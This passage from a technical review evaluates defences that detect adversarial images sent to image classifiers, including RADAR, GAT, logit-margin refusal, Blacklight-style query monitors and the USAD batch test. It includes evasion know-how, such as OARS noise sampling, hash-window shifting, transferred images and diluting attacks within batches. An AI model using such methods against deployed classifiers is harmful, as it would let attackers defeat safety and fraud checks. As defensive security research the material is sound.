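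An AUROC alone usually gives too weak a bound for this check, but one very close to 1 is more informative. The gradient-direction detector by Wu and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.999 against PGD on ResNet-50, apparently at 16/255. At some threshold, its false-positive and false-negative rates therefore add up to at most 4.5%, so robust accuracy with detection would be at least 71.6%. If that held for every attack, it would imply a classifier with at least 71.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the ResNet-50 trained at that budget reaches 19.7%. This gap is a strong reason to treat the 0.999 as a result about PGD only.

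The theorem does not cover patch attacks, which can change one small area of the picture in any way. Its proof adds two changes together and relies on the total being at most twice the size allowed for each. This fails for patches. If the attacker alters a small square in the top left corner and the search alters another in the bottom right, a single patch covering both would have to cover almost the whole picture. The theorem therefore cannot be used to judge the AUROC of 0.99 that Kaul and colleagues report for patches on ImageNet.

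### Results with proofs

A certified defence's score does not depend on the strength of an attack. It counts only images for which there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's label.

Certification also makes the converse theorem practical. The detector tries to prove that no image within ε/2 of the input has a different label, instead of searching for one, and rejects the input if the proof fails. Proof methods sometimes fail even when the classifier is robust, so this version rejects more images than the ideal one. Tramèr notes that Wong and Kolter already used this approach implicitly in 2018.

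He compares a certified CIFAR-10 classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021):

| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Classifier's budget | Certified accuracy of classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

In both rows, the detector's proven accuracy at twice the distance is almost the same as the classifier's. By the converse theorem, Zhang's classifier can be turned into a slow detector with at least 39% accuracy at 8/255. The detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues comes within two percentage points of that and is fast enough to use.

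Tramèr takes the close match as support for the factor of two. The support is limited, because the comparison covers one classifier, one detector and two budgets, all on small pictures. The scores also depend on how good the proof methods are, not only on how robust the networks are. Tramèr points out that unlimited computation clearly helps with certification, since a computer with enough time could check every picture within the budget. A certified detector that scored well above the classifier at half the detector's budget would therefore be much less suspicious than an uncertified one.

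## Training the detector adversarially and letting robust classifiers refuse

Detectors mostly fail against attackers who know about them. One remedy is to train detectors against such attackers, and another is to start from a robust classifier and let it refuse images when its decision is close. Both help somewhat, but most of the protection seems to come from adversarial training and little from the option to refuse. RADAR, a detector from 2024, scores almost perfectly against adaptive attacks on part of ImageNet, but its own results suggest that those attacks were weak.

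### RADAR: attacking the detector during training

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, RADAR is a second network that reads the image and outputs "clean" or "adversarial". The classifier beside it is an ordinary one and stays unchanged. Write f for the classifier, g for the detector and φ for the detector's weights. The objective has the same form as adversarial training:

minimise over φ the average of [ maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) + L(g(x + δ), adversarial) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

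The attack searches for images that fool both networks, and the trainer then adjusts the detector to catch them. This happens in two stages:

1. Train the detector for 20 epochs on clean images and on PGD images made against the classifier alone.
2. Train it for 20 more epochs on batches that are half clean and half attacked. For each batch, attack both networks afresh with the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues.

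Stage 2 takes so much compute that the ImageNet tests cover only 50 randomly chosen classes. They use six architectures, from VGG-11 to ResNet-50, each as both classifier and detector. The perturbation limit is 16/255, four times RobustBench's.

After stage 1, every detector had an AUROC of 1.00 against PGD and 0.00 against the orthogonal attack. A score of 0.00 means the detector rated practically every attacked image less suspicious than every clean one. With false positives set at 5%, the orthogonal attack succeeded at least 97% of the time. After stage 2, its success rate was 0.00 against all six detectors. The table shows the three ResNets after stage 2, and its accuracies under attack count a flagged attack as handled.

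| Network | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, orthogonal | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, PGD (%) | Accuracy, orthogonal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 70.24 | 61.05 | 68.63 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 72.24 | 68.18 | 72.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 74.96 | 74.63 | 74.96 |

The improvement clearly came from adversarial training, since the same detectors were useless against the orthogonal attack without it. The paper also claims that RADAR loses no clean accuracy because the classifier doesn't change, but this ignores false alarms, which at a 5% rate could lower clean accuracy by up to five points.

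### Why RADAR's scores are hard to trust

The final attack was no stronger than the one used in training, because it was the same orthogonal attack at the same budget, plus the closely related selective attack.

The table also shows a weaker attack lowering accuracy more than a stronger one. PGD is not designed to evade the detector, but it lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by nine points, while the orthogonal attack lowers it by less than two. The orthogonal attack must therefore have missed adversarial images that PGD found.

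Results at smaller budgets also suggest that the near-zero success rate reported at 16/255 is too low. The orthogonal attack generally succeeds more often as the budget shrinks, reaching 17% at worst on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so if the same detectors were used at every budget, at least 17% of attacks could also succeed against the weakest detector at 16/255.

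The attack's step size may be part of the problem. It was 0.03, nearly half the budget of 16/255, so the search could easily skip over subtle changes. Rerunning the attack with smaller steps and many restarts would be an easy way to check.

The paper also treats the change in the attacker's loss as evidence of robustness. Before stage 2, the loss fell to zero within a few steps, and afterwards it levelled off at a value orders of magnitude higher. A robust detector would cause this, but so would gradient masking. A black-box attack such as Square Attack could help to distinguish between the two.

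Tramèr's factor of two gives another reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 version's reported rates imply about 88% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. That in turn implies a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas the best CIFAR-10 classifiers reach about 74%. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 70% at 8/255, but that result covers only 50 classes, which are easier to tell apart than all 1,000, and there is no good baseline for them.

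### GAT: one detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for every class. Their defence usually goes by the name GAT. Its "dog" detector, for example, has to accept clean photographs of dogs and reject photographs of anything else, even when an attacker has altered them to look like dogs to the detector. For class k, the detector h_k has weights θ_k, and the training solves:

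minimise over θ_k: average over other classes of [ maximum of L(h_k(x + δ), reject) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ] + average over class k of L(h_k(x), accept)

The trainer attacks only the images from other classes, which makes the training asymmetrical. An operator can then use the detectors in two ways:

- In integrated mode, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label accepts or refuses the image.
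- In generative mode, there is no separate classifier. The label is the class whose detector gives the highest score, and the system refuses if even that score is low.

The ImageNet test covers one detector, a ResNet-50 that Yin and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise dogs in Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet classes into a few broad categories. The perturbation budget was 0.02, or about 5/255. The detector had an AUROC of 0.972 against the 40-step PGD attack used in training, and 0.969 against an attack with 200 steps, each twice as large.

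That is a more convincing check than RADAR's, because the test attack was stronger than the training attack. But the task is much easier than ImageNet classification, because the detector never has to tell one breed from another. Yin and colleagues didn't test a whole system on ImageNet, which would need a detector for each of the 1,000 classes, and they describe the amount of computation as a major drawback.

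The defence's designers did test whole systems on CIFAR-10, using an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold, because it was simple and its designers' evaluation looked sound, but they then found a flaw in the attack's loss function. In integrated mode, the only detector that matters is the one for the label the classifier has chosen. Once the classifier gave a wrong label, however, the attack raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes, which might belong to a different class. In generative mode, the attack could increase the loss by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the label unchanged.

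Their replacement tries each of the nine wrong classes in turn. It first makes the system choose that class, then raises the score of that class's detector, and finally keeps the best of the nine results. With 8/255 changes and 5% false positives, the robust accuracies were:

| Mode | Designers' attack (%) | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30 | 11 |
| Generative | 55 | 37 |

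Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered the figure by only about one more point, so GAT has some real robustness. Still, 37% is slightly below what ordinary adversarial training achieves without any refusals. For comparison, Yin and colleagues list a robust classifier from Mądry and colleagues at 46.9% under PGD with the same budget.

GAT's generative mode is stronger because the attacker has to beat the detector for the true class as well as pass the threshold. In that mode, though, GAT is effectively a robust classifier with a refusal threshold. The separate detectors don't seem to add protection beyond ordinary adversarial training.

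Tramèr and colleagues suspect that GAT's training attack was too weak, and they saw the same problem in ME-Net, a defence that randomly drops pixels and rebuilds the picture. Combined with adversarial training, ME-Net kept 32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while the same ResNet-18 kept over 40% with adversarial training alone. ME-Net's training attack didn't average over the random choices, so it probably failed to find the worst images. An extra component can therefore reduce robustness if it makes good attacks harder to find during training.

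### Refusing when the decision is close

A robust classifier can also refuse images without a separate detector. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, studied a signal that takes only one run of the classifier, the logit margin:

logit margin = highest class score − second-highest class score

They wanted to know whether it can stand in for the input margin, the size of the smallest change to the image that alters its predicted label. An image is brittle at a budget ε if its input margin is at most ε. Computing the exact input margin is impractical, so they estimated it with FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that looks for a minimal change.

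A network is margin-consistent if ranking images by input margin gives the same order as ranking them by logit margin. For any perturbation budget, some threshold on the logit margin then perfectly separates brittle images from robust ones. If the two rankings disagree on a pair of images, a budget between their input margins makes one brittle and the other robust, and no threshold on the logit margin can classify both correctly.

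Real networks come fairly close. Ngnawé and colleagues tested five robust ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each at 4/255. The table leaves out one of them, the ResNet-18. Kendall's τ is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Network | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False positives at 95% true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.950 | 24.9% |
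| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.950 | 25.1% |
| ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.963 | 25.7% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 0.63 | 0.910 | 36.5% |

These scores measure how well the rule identifies clean images that someone could attack successfully. A true positive is a vulnerable clean image that the rule flags, and a false positive is a robust image that it flags. An AUROC of 0.95 on this task doesn't directly measure how many attacked images the rule would catch, so it isn't comparable to the 0.98 of prime quantization.

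The two tasks are still related, because a successfully attacked image is also brittle. It lies within ε of an original with a different label, so an exact test for brittleness would flag it. But the logit margin only estimates brittleness, and an attacker can look for an image with a wrong label and a large logit margin.

Ngnawé and colleagues leave attacks of this kind to later work, but they report that, on small images, FAB's adversarial images had logit margins far below the refusal threshold. For one CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, 99% of the margins were at or below 0.13, and the threshold was 5.06. However, FAB looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and the top two scores are almost equal there. PGD pushes further into the wrong class, so it would be a much harder test.

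How well the rule works also depends on the network. The logit margin worked poorly for two of the 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.83. A small extra network, trained to predict the input margin from the classifier's features, raised these to 0.88 and 0.94. An operator should therefore check margin consistency on a sample of attacked images before relying on the rule.

### The same budget with and without refusal

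Salman's ResNet-50, with its 64.0% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, makes it possible to work out what refusal costs. Suppose the operator sets the logit-margin threshold to flag 95% of brittle images, which also flags 24.9% of robust ones. If those rates hold for correctly labelled images, the result is:

| Correctly labelled clean images | Share of all images (%) | Refused (%) | Kept (%) |
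|---|---|---|---|
| Robust at 4/255 | 35.0 | 8.7 | 26.3 |
| Brittle at 4/255 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 1.5 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 64.0 | 36.3 | 27.7 |

Refusal lowers clean accuracy from 64.0% to about 27.7%. Robust accuracy with detection can't exceed that figure, so it also falls, from 35.0% to between 26.3% and 27.7%. Even if the rule caught every attacked image, the defence would do worse by this measure than the same network without refusal.

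The rates probably differ a little between correctly and wrongly labelled images, which would shift these figures. But the main problem is the threshold, which refuses a quarter of the images that the network already labelled correctly under attack and nearly all of those that refusal might have rescued.

A more lenient threshold could do better. With an ideal search instead of the logit margin, the ConvNeXt-B discussed earlier would gain about 11 points of robust accuracy at 4/255 and lose nine points of clean accuracy. To measure how much of that gain the logit margin can achieve, evaluators would need to try several thresholds and, for each, run PGD towards wrong labels with margins above that threshold.

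When attacks aren't the immediate concern, an operator could still use the strict threshold to choose which decisions need a slower check. About 95% of the correctly labelled images it keeps are robust, compared with 55% before refusal. Ngnawé and colleagues also use margins to estimate a network's robust accuracy on 10,000 small images by attacking only 500 of them.

### A robust network that checks an ordinary one

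Instead of refusing on its own account, a robust network can check the answers of an ordinary classifier. The defence in *Learning to Verify* keeps the classifier fixed and trains a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the correct label from attacked images. The suspicion score is:

s(x) = 1 − the verifier's probability for the classifier's label

If the classifier outputs "lorry" and the verifier gives "lorry" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. The system refuses if the score exceeds the threshold for that label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the thresholds on clean images to give about 5% false positives.

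The training attack is designed to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label, push the verifier away from the correct label, and make the classifier's internal signals resemble those for a genuine member of the wrong class. For the last of these, it uses activation signatures, which are sets of up to 256 internal signals per class that differ between genuine members and attacked images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10. The training attack used seven PGD steps and the test attacks used 80, at 8/255. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector. The last column gives the best result among four older detectors, each tested with an attack aimed at its own score.

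| Data | Verifier, PGD | Verifier, Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 budget 3.0 | Best older detector, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 98% |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% | 97% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% | 99.7% |

Two other ℓ∞ attacks that weren't used to train the verifier succeeded about as often as PGD, which makes these figures more believable than RADAR's. The results are also much worse than RADAR's, with more than half the attacks succeeding at the training budget and nearly all the ℓ2 attacks succeeding on two of the datasets. That ℓ2 budget is six times RobustBench's for CIFAR-10.

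Almost all the benefit comes from adversarial training. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, removing it raised the share of attacks that got through from 54% to 99.8%. Removing the signatures lowered that share from 57% to 51%, but made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, the published rates imply a robust accuracy with detection of roughly 34% to 42%. A ResNet-18 that Ngnawé and colleagues trained with standard adversarial training reaches 36.9% at the same budget without refusing any inputs, and a better-trained one in their comparison reaches 55.5%. The verifier's figure also somewhat overstates its robustness, because its attacker had to produce one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label.

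The verifier does preserve clean accuracy. Even if every false alarm falls on a correctly labelled image, the system's accuracy is still about 87%, compared with 82% for the first of those robust ResNet-18s. The system needs a second network and one extra forward pass per image.

### Putting refusal into the loss

The defences above add a threshold after training. A trainer could instead give the network an extra output, ⊥, for refusal and reward its proper use. A loss that matches robust accuracy with detection would be:

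training loss = −log p_y(x) + β × maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log [ p_y(x + δ) + p_⊥(x + δ) ]

Here p_y and p_⊥ are the probabilities of the correct label and of refusal. Only the correct label lowers the loss on a clean image, but refusal lowers it equally well on an attacked image, so the network needn't recover the label there. Removing p_⊥ from the loss gives adversarial training on clean and attacked images together. The weight β sets how much protection matters relative to clean accuracy.

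Carlini and Wagner broke a similar defence in 2017, an extra "adversarial" class, but its designers had trained it on fixed attacks. Adversarially training a classifier that can refuse requires an attack that finds images that get a wrong label and avoid refusal, and the attack must find them again after every update. If the attack is weak, training risks the same failure as one-step adversarial training.

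Shah and colleagues studied calibrated losses for robust classifiers with a reject option in a 2024 paper, which *Learning to Verify* cites. A direct test of the refusal output on ImageNet would train two ResNet-50s at 4/255 with the same recipe, one with the refusal output and one without, and attack each with a search designed for it. RADAR's results on 50 classes and GAT's on a single dog detector are too limited to predict the outcome.

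## Detecting attacks from batches of images or sequences of queries

Every detector described above works on one image at a time. A service that handles many images can also look for attacks across them. Comparing each new query with earlier ones can reveal an attacker who lacks the model's weights, because such an attacker usually has to send thousands of near-copies of one picture. The service can also compare a batch of recent images with a set of clean ones.

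Batch tests and query monitors both catch nearly every standard attack at a budget of 4/255 or above in their designers' ImageNet tests. But an attacker can evade a query monitor by making the adversarial image on another network and sending it once, and can evade a batch test by sending only one attacked image in fifty.

### Fingerprints of earlier queries

An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers has to query it repeatedly to find where those answers change. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, put the number of queries at about 20,000 to 24,000 for HopSkipJump, an efficient attack that needs only the predicted labels, and 30,000 to 35,000 for the older Boundary attack. Nearly all of these queries are slight variations on one photograph, and ordinary users seldom send such variations.

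A query monitor, also known as a stateful detector, keeps a record of past queries and looks for such near-copies. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, describe a monitor of that name which stores short codes instead of pictures:

1. Round every pixel value down to a coarse level. The levels are 50 brightness steps apart, so 120 and 124 both become 100.
2. Slide a short window along the list of rounded values, and turn the contents of each window into a code with a hash function. Identical windows get the same code, but changing a single rounded value gives an unrelated one.
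3. Keep some of these codes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries from all accounts, and flag the query if enough codes match.

Comparing queries across accounts matters because an earlier monitor by Chen, Carlini and Wagner checked each account separately, so an attacker could evade it by using several accounts.

Li and colleagues report that Blacklight often detects an attack after a few queries. They also simulated attackers who know the exact gradient at every query. Blacklight detected all the attackers that imitated the Carlini–Wagner attack and 81% of those that imitated PGD.

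### Noise that hides the resemblance

Fingerprints stop matching once the queries differ enough. Suppose each window covers 50 values and the next query changes every value by one brightness step. Each value has roughly a 1 in 50 chance of crossing to another level, so about 36% of the windows keep their code. If every value changes by four steps, only about 1.5% do. The attacker therefore wants queries that differ enough to avoid a flag but not so much that the answers become useless.

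Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, turned this into a general method called oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), which uses the monitor's refusals as information. The attacker first sends similar pictures to learn how much random noise avoids a flag, then runs an existing black-box attack with noise of that size and draws a new query whenever the monitor refuses one.

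In tests on four monitors, including Blacklight, at least one of six OARS attacks succeeded 99% of the time against each monitor. Changing the monitors' settings did not stop the attacks. The tests included ImageNet, using a ResNet-152 with 78.31% clean accuracy, but the 99% figure summarises results across four datasets and is not specific to ImageNet.

In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet tests of Blacklight, OARS succeeded within 50,000 queries on 35% of 20 photographs with HopSkipJump and on 55% with the Boundary attack. The successful HopSkipJump runs took 23,075 queries on average, about as many as they would need without a defence. Neither attack succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so this version of OARS may be weaker than the original.

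They also found a way to evade Blacklight with much less probing. The attack shifts one value in every window by a whole level, up or down at random, so almost no code matches an earlier one.

### Adding the classifier's answers

A stricter monitor could flag queries that resemble each other less closely, but it would also flag more harmless ones. A security camera, for example, sends thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee and colleagues therefore use similarity only as a filter, called Phase 1. It works much like Blacklight, rounding to levels 80 steps apart with some secret randomness.

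Phase 2 examines the soft labels, which are the probabilities that the classifier gave for these similar queries. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to follow a pattern over time. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in harmless frames. They take the class predicted for the first query, follow its probability through at least 15 queries, and apply the Ljung–Box test:

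Q = n(n + 2) × sum over lags k of r_k² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries, and r_k is the correlation between each probability and the one k queries earlier. The method flags the sequence if a Q that large would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

The next table shows how many sequences each monitor flagged out of 100 ImageNet sequences of each kind. Each sequence has 50 queries. The retuned Blacklight uses settings that Lee and colleagues chose to maximise its accuracy.

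| Kind of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, retuned | Soft-label method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Random photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The soft-label method makes no mistakes here, although 100 camera sequences are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3%. In a longer stream that mixed attacks with harmless images, its average false-positive rate on ImageNet was 6%, against 42% for Blacklight. Lee and colleagues define this rate in two ways, as a share of harmless queries and as a share of flagged ones. Real footage could be harder, because the classifier's probability for "car" may rise steadily without any attack as a car drives slowly towards the camera.

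The paper is inconsistent about how well OARS works against the new method. Lee and colleagues write in their discussion that OARS still succeeds, but only by adding so much noise that the attack becomes pointless. But their results show no successes against Phase 1 within 50,000 queries. For HopSkipJump on ImageNet, OARS settled on noise of up to 17.9 brightness steps, compared with 8.1 against Blacklight. No successes on 20 photographs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

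A better attack might also do more damage. Because the rounding is random, Phase 1 sometimes misses a similar pair, and OARS then sets its noise too low. An attacker who repeated each probe several times would get a better estimate of the noise needed. Lee and colleagues ran OARS only against Phase 1, so they did not test whether an attacker could hide the pattern in the soft labels.

### One transferred image

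Tuning a query monitor doesn't help against an attacker who can craft an adversarial image without querying the service. The attacker can run PGD on a different ImageNet network and send the service only the finished image, so the monitor has no earlier query to match it with.

The picture may fail to fool the service, since transfer rates vary widely. Lee and colleagues leave this attack out of their study partly because training a substitute for an ImageNet model is expensive. But an attacker may not need to train one, because anyone can download trained ImageNet networks, as Lee and colleagues did for their experiments. An attacker can also try again with a different photograph, and the two attempts will not resemble each other.

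### Testing a batch against clean images

A batch test can catch transferred images if enough of them arrive close together. The operator keeps a reference set X of clean images, collects a batch Y of recent ones, and runs a two-sample test, which checks whether both sets could come from the same source. The operator chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, usually 5%.

A permutation test then sets the threshold:

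1. Compute a statistic T(X, Y) that tends to be large when the two sets differ.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and deal them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute T for the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 shuffled values.
5. Raise an alarm if at most four of them are as large as the original value.

If the batch is clean, the original split is as likely as any of the 100 shuffled ones to produce a high value, so the chance that its value ranks among the top five of 101 is at most 5/101, just under 5%. This limit holds for any statistic and any batch size, as long as the clean images are independent draws from the same source as the reference set. The choice of statistic affects the power, which is the share of attacked batches that the test flags.

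### Three statistics

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of images within each set with the similarity between the sets:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The kernel k measures how similar two images are. Here it is exp(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / b²), where f(x) is the list of features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and b sets the scale. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages should be about equal, so they cancel. SAMMD, a detector that Gao and colleagues published in 2021, applies MMD to features of this kind.

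Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that MMD mainly picks up a shift in the average position of the features and can miss a change in their spread when the batch is small. Their detector, USAD, replaces MMD with two other statistics.

Variance discrepancy (VD) compares the spread directly:

V(X) = 1 − average k(x, x′), and VD = (V(X) − V(Y))²

If the average similarity is 0.3 between two clean images and 0.5 between two attacked images, the spreads are 0.7 and 0.5, and VD is 0.04.

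Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares how the features change under noise. For each image, USAD adds faint random noise 200 times and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features, which describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. It then applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of to the features. Zhou and colleagues expect the features of attacked images to be less stable because these images often lie near a boundary between classes.

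USAD combines the two into one number:

T = vᵀ S⁻¹ v, with v = (VD, PCD)

S is the covariance matrix of the two statistics on clean images. Dividing by it gives less weight to a statistic that varies a lot even on clean images, and avoids double-counting evidence the two statistics share.

### USAD on ImageNet

The next table gives the percentage of ImageNet batches that raised an alarm, with ResNet-50 as the classifier and a 5% false-alarm rate. Each batch contained 50 images, all attacked. The table shows four of the five attacks that Zhou and colleagues ran.

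| Attack | USAD, 1/255 | USAD, 2/255 | USAD, 4/255 | SAMMD, 1/255 | SAMMD, 2/255 | SAMMD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 74.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 10.7 | 31.0 | 95.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 49.1 |
| PGD | 21.7 | 81.3 | 99.4 | 9.0 | 16.9 | 45.0 |
| Fast gradient sign | 13.5 | 31.2 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 40.2 |

USAD is clearly better than SAMMD, and at RobustBench's budget of 4/255 it catches almost every batch. At 1/255 it misses most PGD batches on ResNet-50, although it catches every batch on a ViT-B/16. An attacker may lose little by staying at 1/255, because AutoAttack at that budget still fooled an undefended network almost every time in tests by Lorenz and colleagues.

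The iterative attacks took only five steps, so stronger versions might leave different traces. For each attack, the batches all came from the same 500 attacked images, so averaging over 1,000 repetitions makes the figures steadier without enlarging the sample.

### Small batches and diluted attacks

On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues varied only the attack, the budget and the network. They varied batch size and the share of attacked images on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. When PGD at 4/255 had altered every image, USAD flagged every batch of ten, while SAMMD flagged 29% of batches of ten and 83% of batches of 50.

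Mixing in clean images makes detection much harder. The next table shows the percentage of batches on which USAD raised an alarm, with PGD at 8/255 and a reference set of 100 images.

| Share of images attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0 | 88.9 | 96.1 |
| 5% | 15.0 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| 2% | 5.0 | 9.4 | 11.1 |

With one attacked image in a batch of 50, the alarm rate is the same as the false-alarm rate. Larger batches help less than one might expect, because the power depends on an effective sample size:

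N = nm / (n + m)

Here n is the size of the reference set and m the size of the batch. With n fixed at 100, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective sample size N only from 33 to 91. Zhou and colleagues show that when the attacked share is halved, detection requires about four times the effective sample size. A larger reference set should therefore help more than even larger batches.

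In the earlier example, a website receives a million photographs, 100 of them adversarial. Testing them in batches of 50 with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms. If the attacked images arrive one at a time, the batches that contain them will hardly differ from clean ones. If all 100 arrive together and fill two batches, the test would probably catch both.

### USAD's adaptive tests

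Zhou and colleagues also ran PGD on CIFAR-10 to both raise the classifier's loss and lower USAD's statistic. At 4/255, USAD still caught 81.8% of batches of ten and every batch of 30 or more. They conclude that a larger batch restores the power lost to an adaptive attack.

Another of their tests suggests that conclusion is too strong. An adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack with 200 steps reduced USAD's detection rate to 44.8%, even with 50 attacked images in each batch. The average ℓ2 change was only 0.072, about a seventh of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 budget, so the attacker could have made much larger changes within that budget. USAD still did better than PFD, a recent single-image detector, which caught none of the images when the attack targeted it.

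Both attacks filled the whole batch with attacked images. An attacker who knows about the test and can wait would find it easier to mix a few attacked images into many ordinary ones.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from a batch test is evidence that the recent images differ from the reference set. The cause may be harmless, such as a new camera, a change of season or a new group of users. Zhou and colleagues tested batches from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs that closely resembles CIFAR-10. VD raised false alarms on 9.75% of the batches and PCD on 7.77%, instead of the intended 5%.

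Raising the thresholds could reduce the false alarms on CIFAR-10.1. With these limited to 1%, each statistic still detected more than 99% of PGD batches at 4/255. But an operator can adjust for a harmless change in the data only after collecting examples of it, and many real changes will be larger than the one in CIFAR-10.1.

A batch can also raise an alarm because its images are not independent. For example, fifty photographs of one user's dog have much more in common than fifty random photographs, and VD responds to that kind of difference.

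A correct alarm doesn't identify the attacked images or their correct labels. Zhou and colleagues show how to split VD and PCD into a contribution from each image, so that an operator can inspect the most suspicious images first, but the false-alarm guarantee applies only to the whole batch. A query monitor is more specific because it identifies the similar queries, so an operator can trace them to the accounts that sent them. It doesn't show whether the attacker has already found an image that fools the classifier.

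### Why these results do not belong beside robust accuracy

USAD's 100% against AutoAttack at 4/255 is the share of batches it detected, where every image in a batch came from that attack. It is not comparable to robust accuracy, which is the share of individual images classified correctly in the worst case. The ResNet-50 used with USAD is still undefended, so it mislabels the attacked images.

In a worst-case evaluation, the attacker would choose how many images to alter. If only one image in a batch of 50 were altered, USAD's alarm rate would probably be close to 5%. The 100% is not a worst-case figure, so Tramèr's theorem, which concerns worst cases, gives no reason to doubt it.

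The results for query monitors apply only to attackers who lack the model's weights. A monitor does nothing to stop a white-box attacker, which is the kind of attacker used to measure robust accuracy.

Evidence on query monitoring is most useful to a company that sells access to a classifier, keeps the weights secret and can suspend accounts. It matters much less for a classifier inside a phone or a car, because an attacker can buy the product and query its classifier in private.

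Batch tests suit a provider that expects attacks in bursts and can wait for a few dozen images. USAD takes about 0.8 seconds per ImageNet batch, and VD alone takes 0.015 seconds. After an alarm, the provider can slow down the sender or switch to checks that need more computation. Zhou and colleagues also suggest screening batches of training data from outside suppliers, where there is time to inspect a suspicious batch before anyone uses it.
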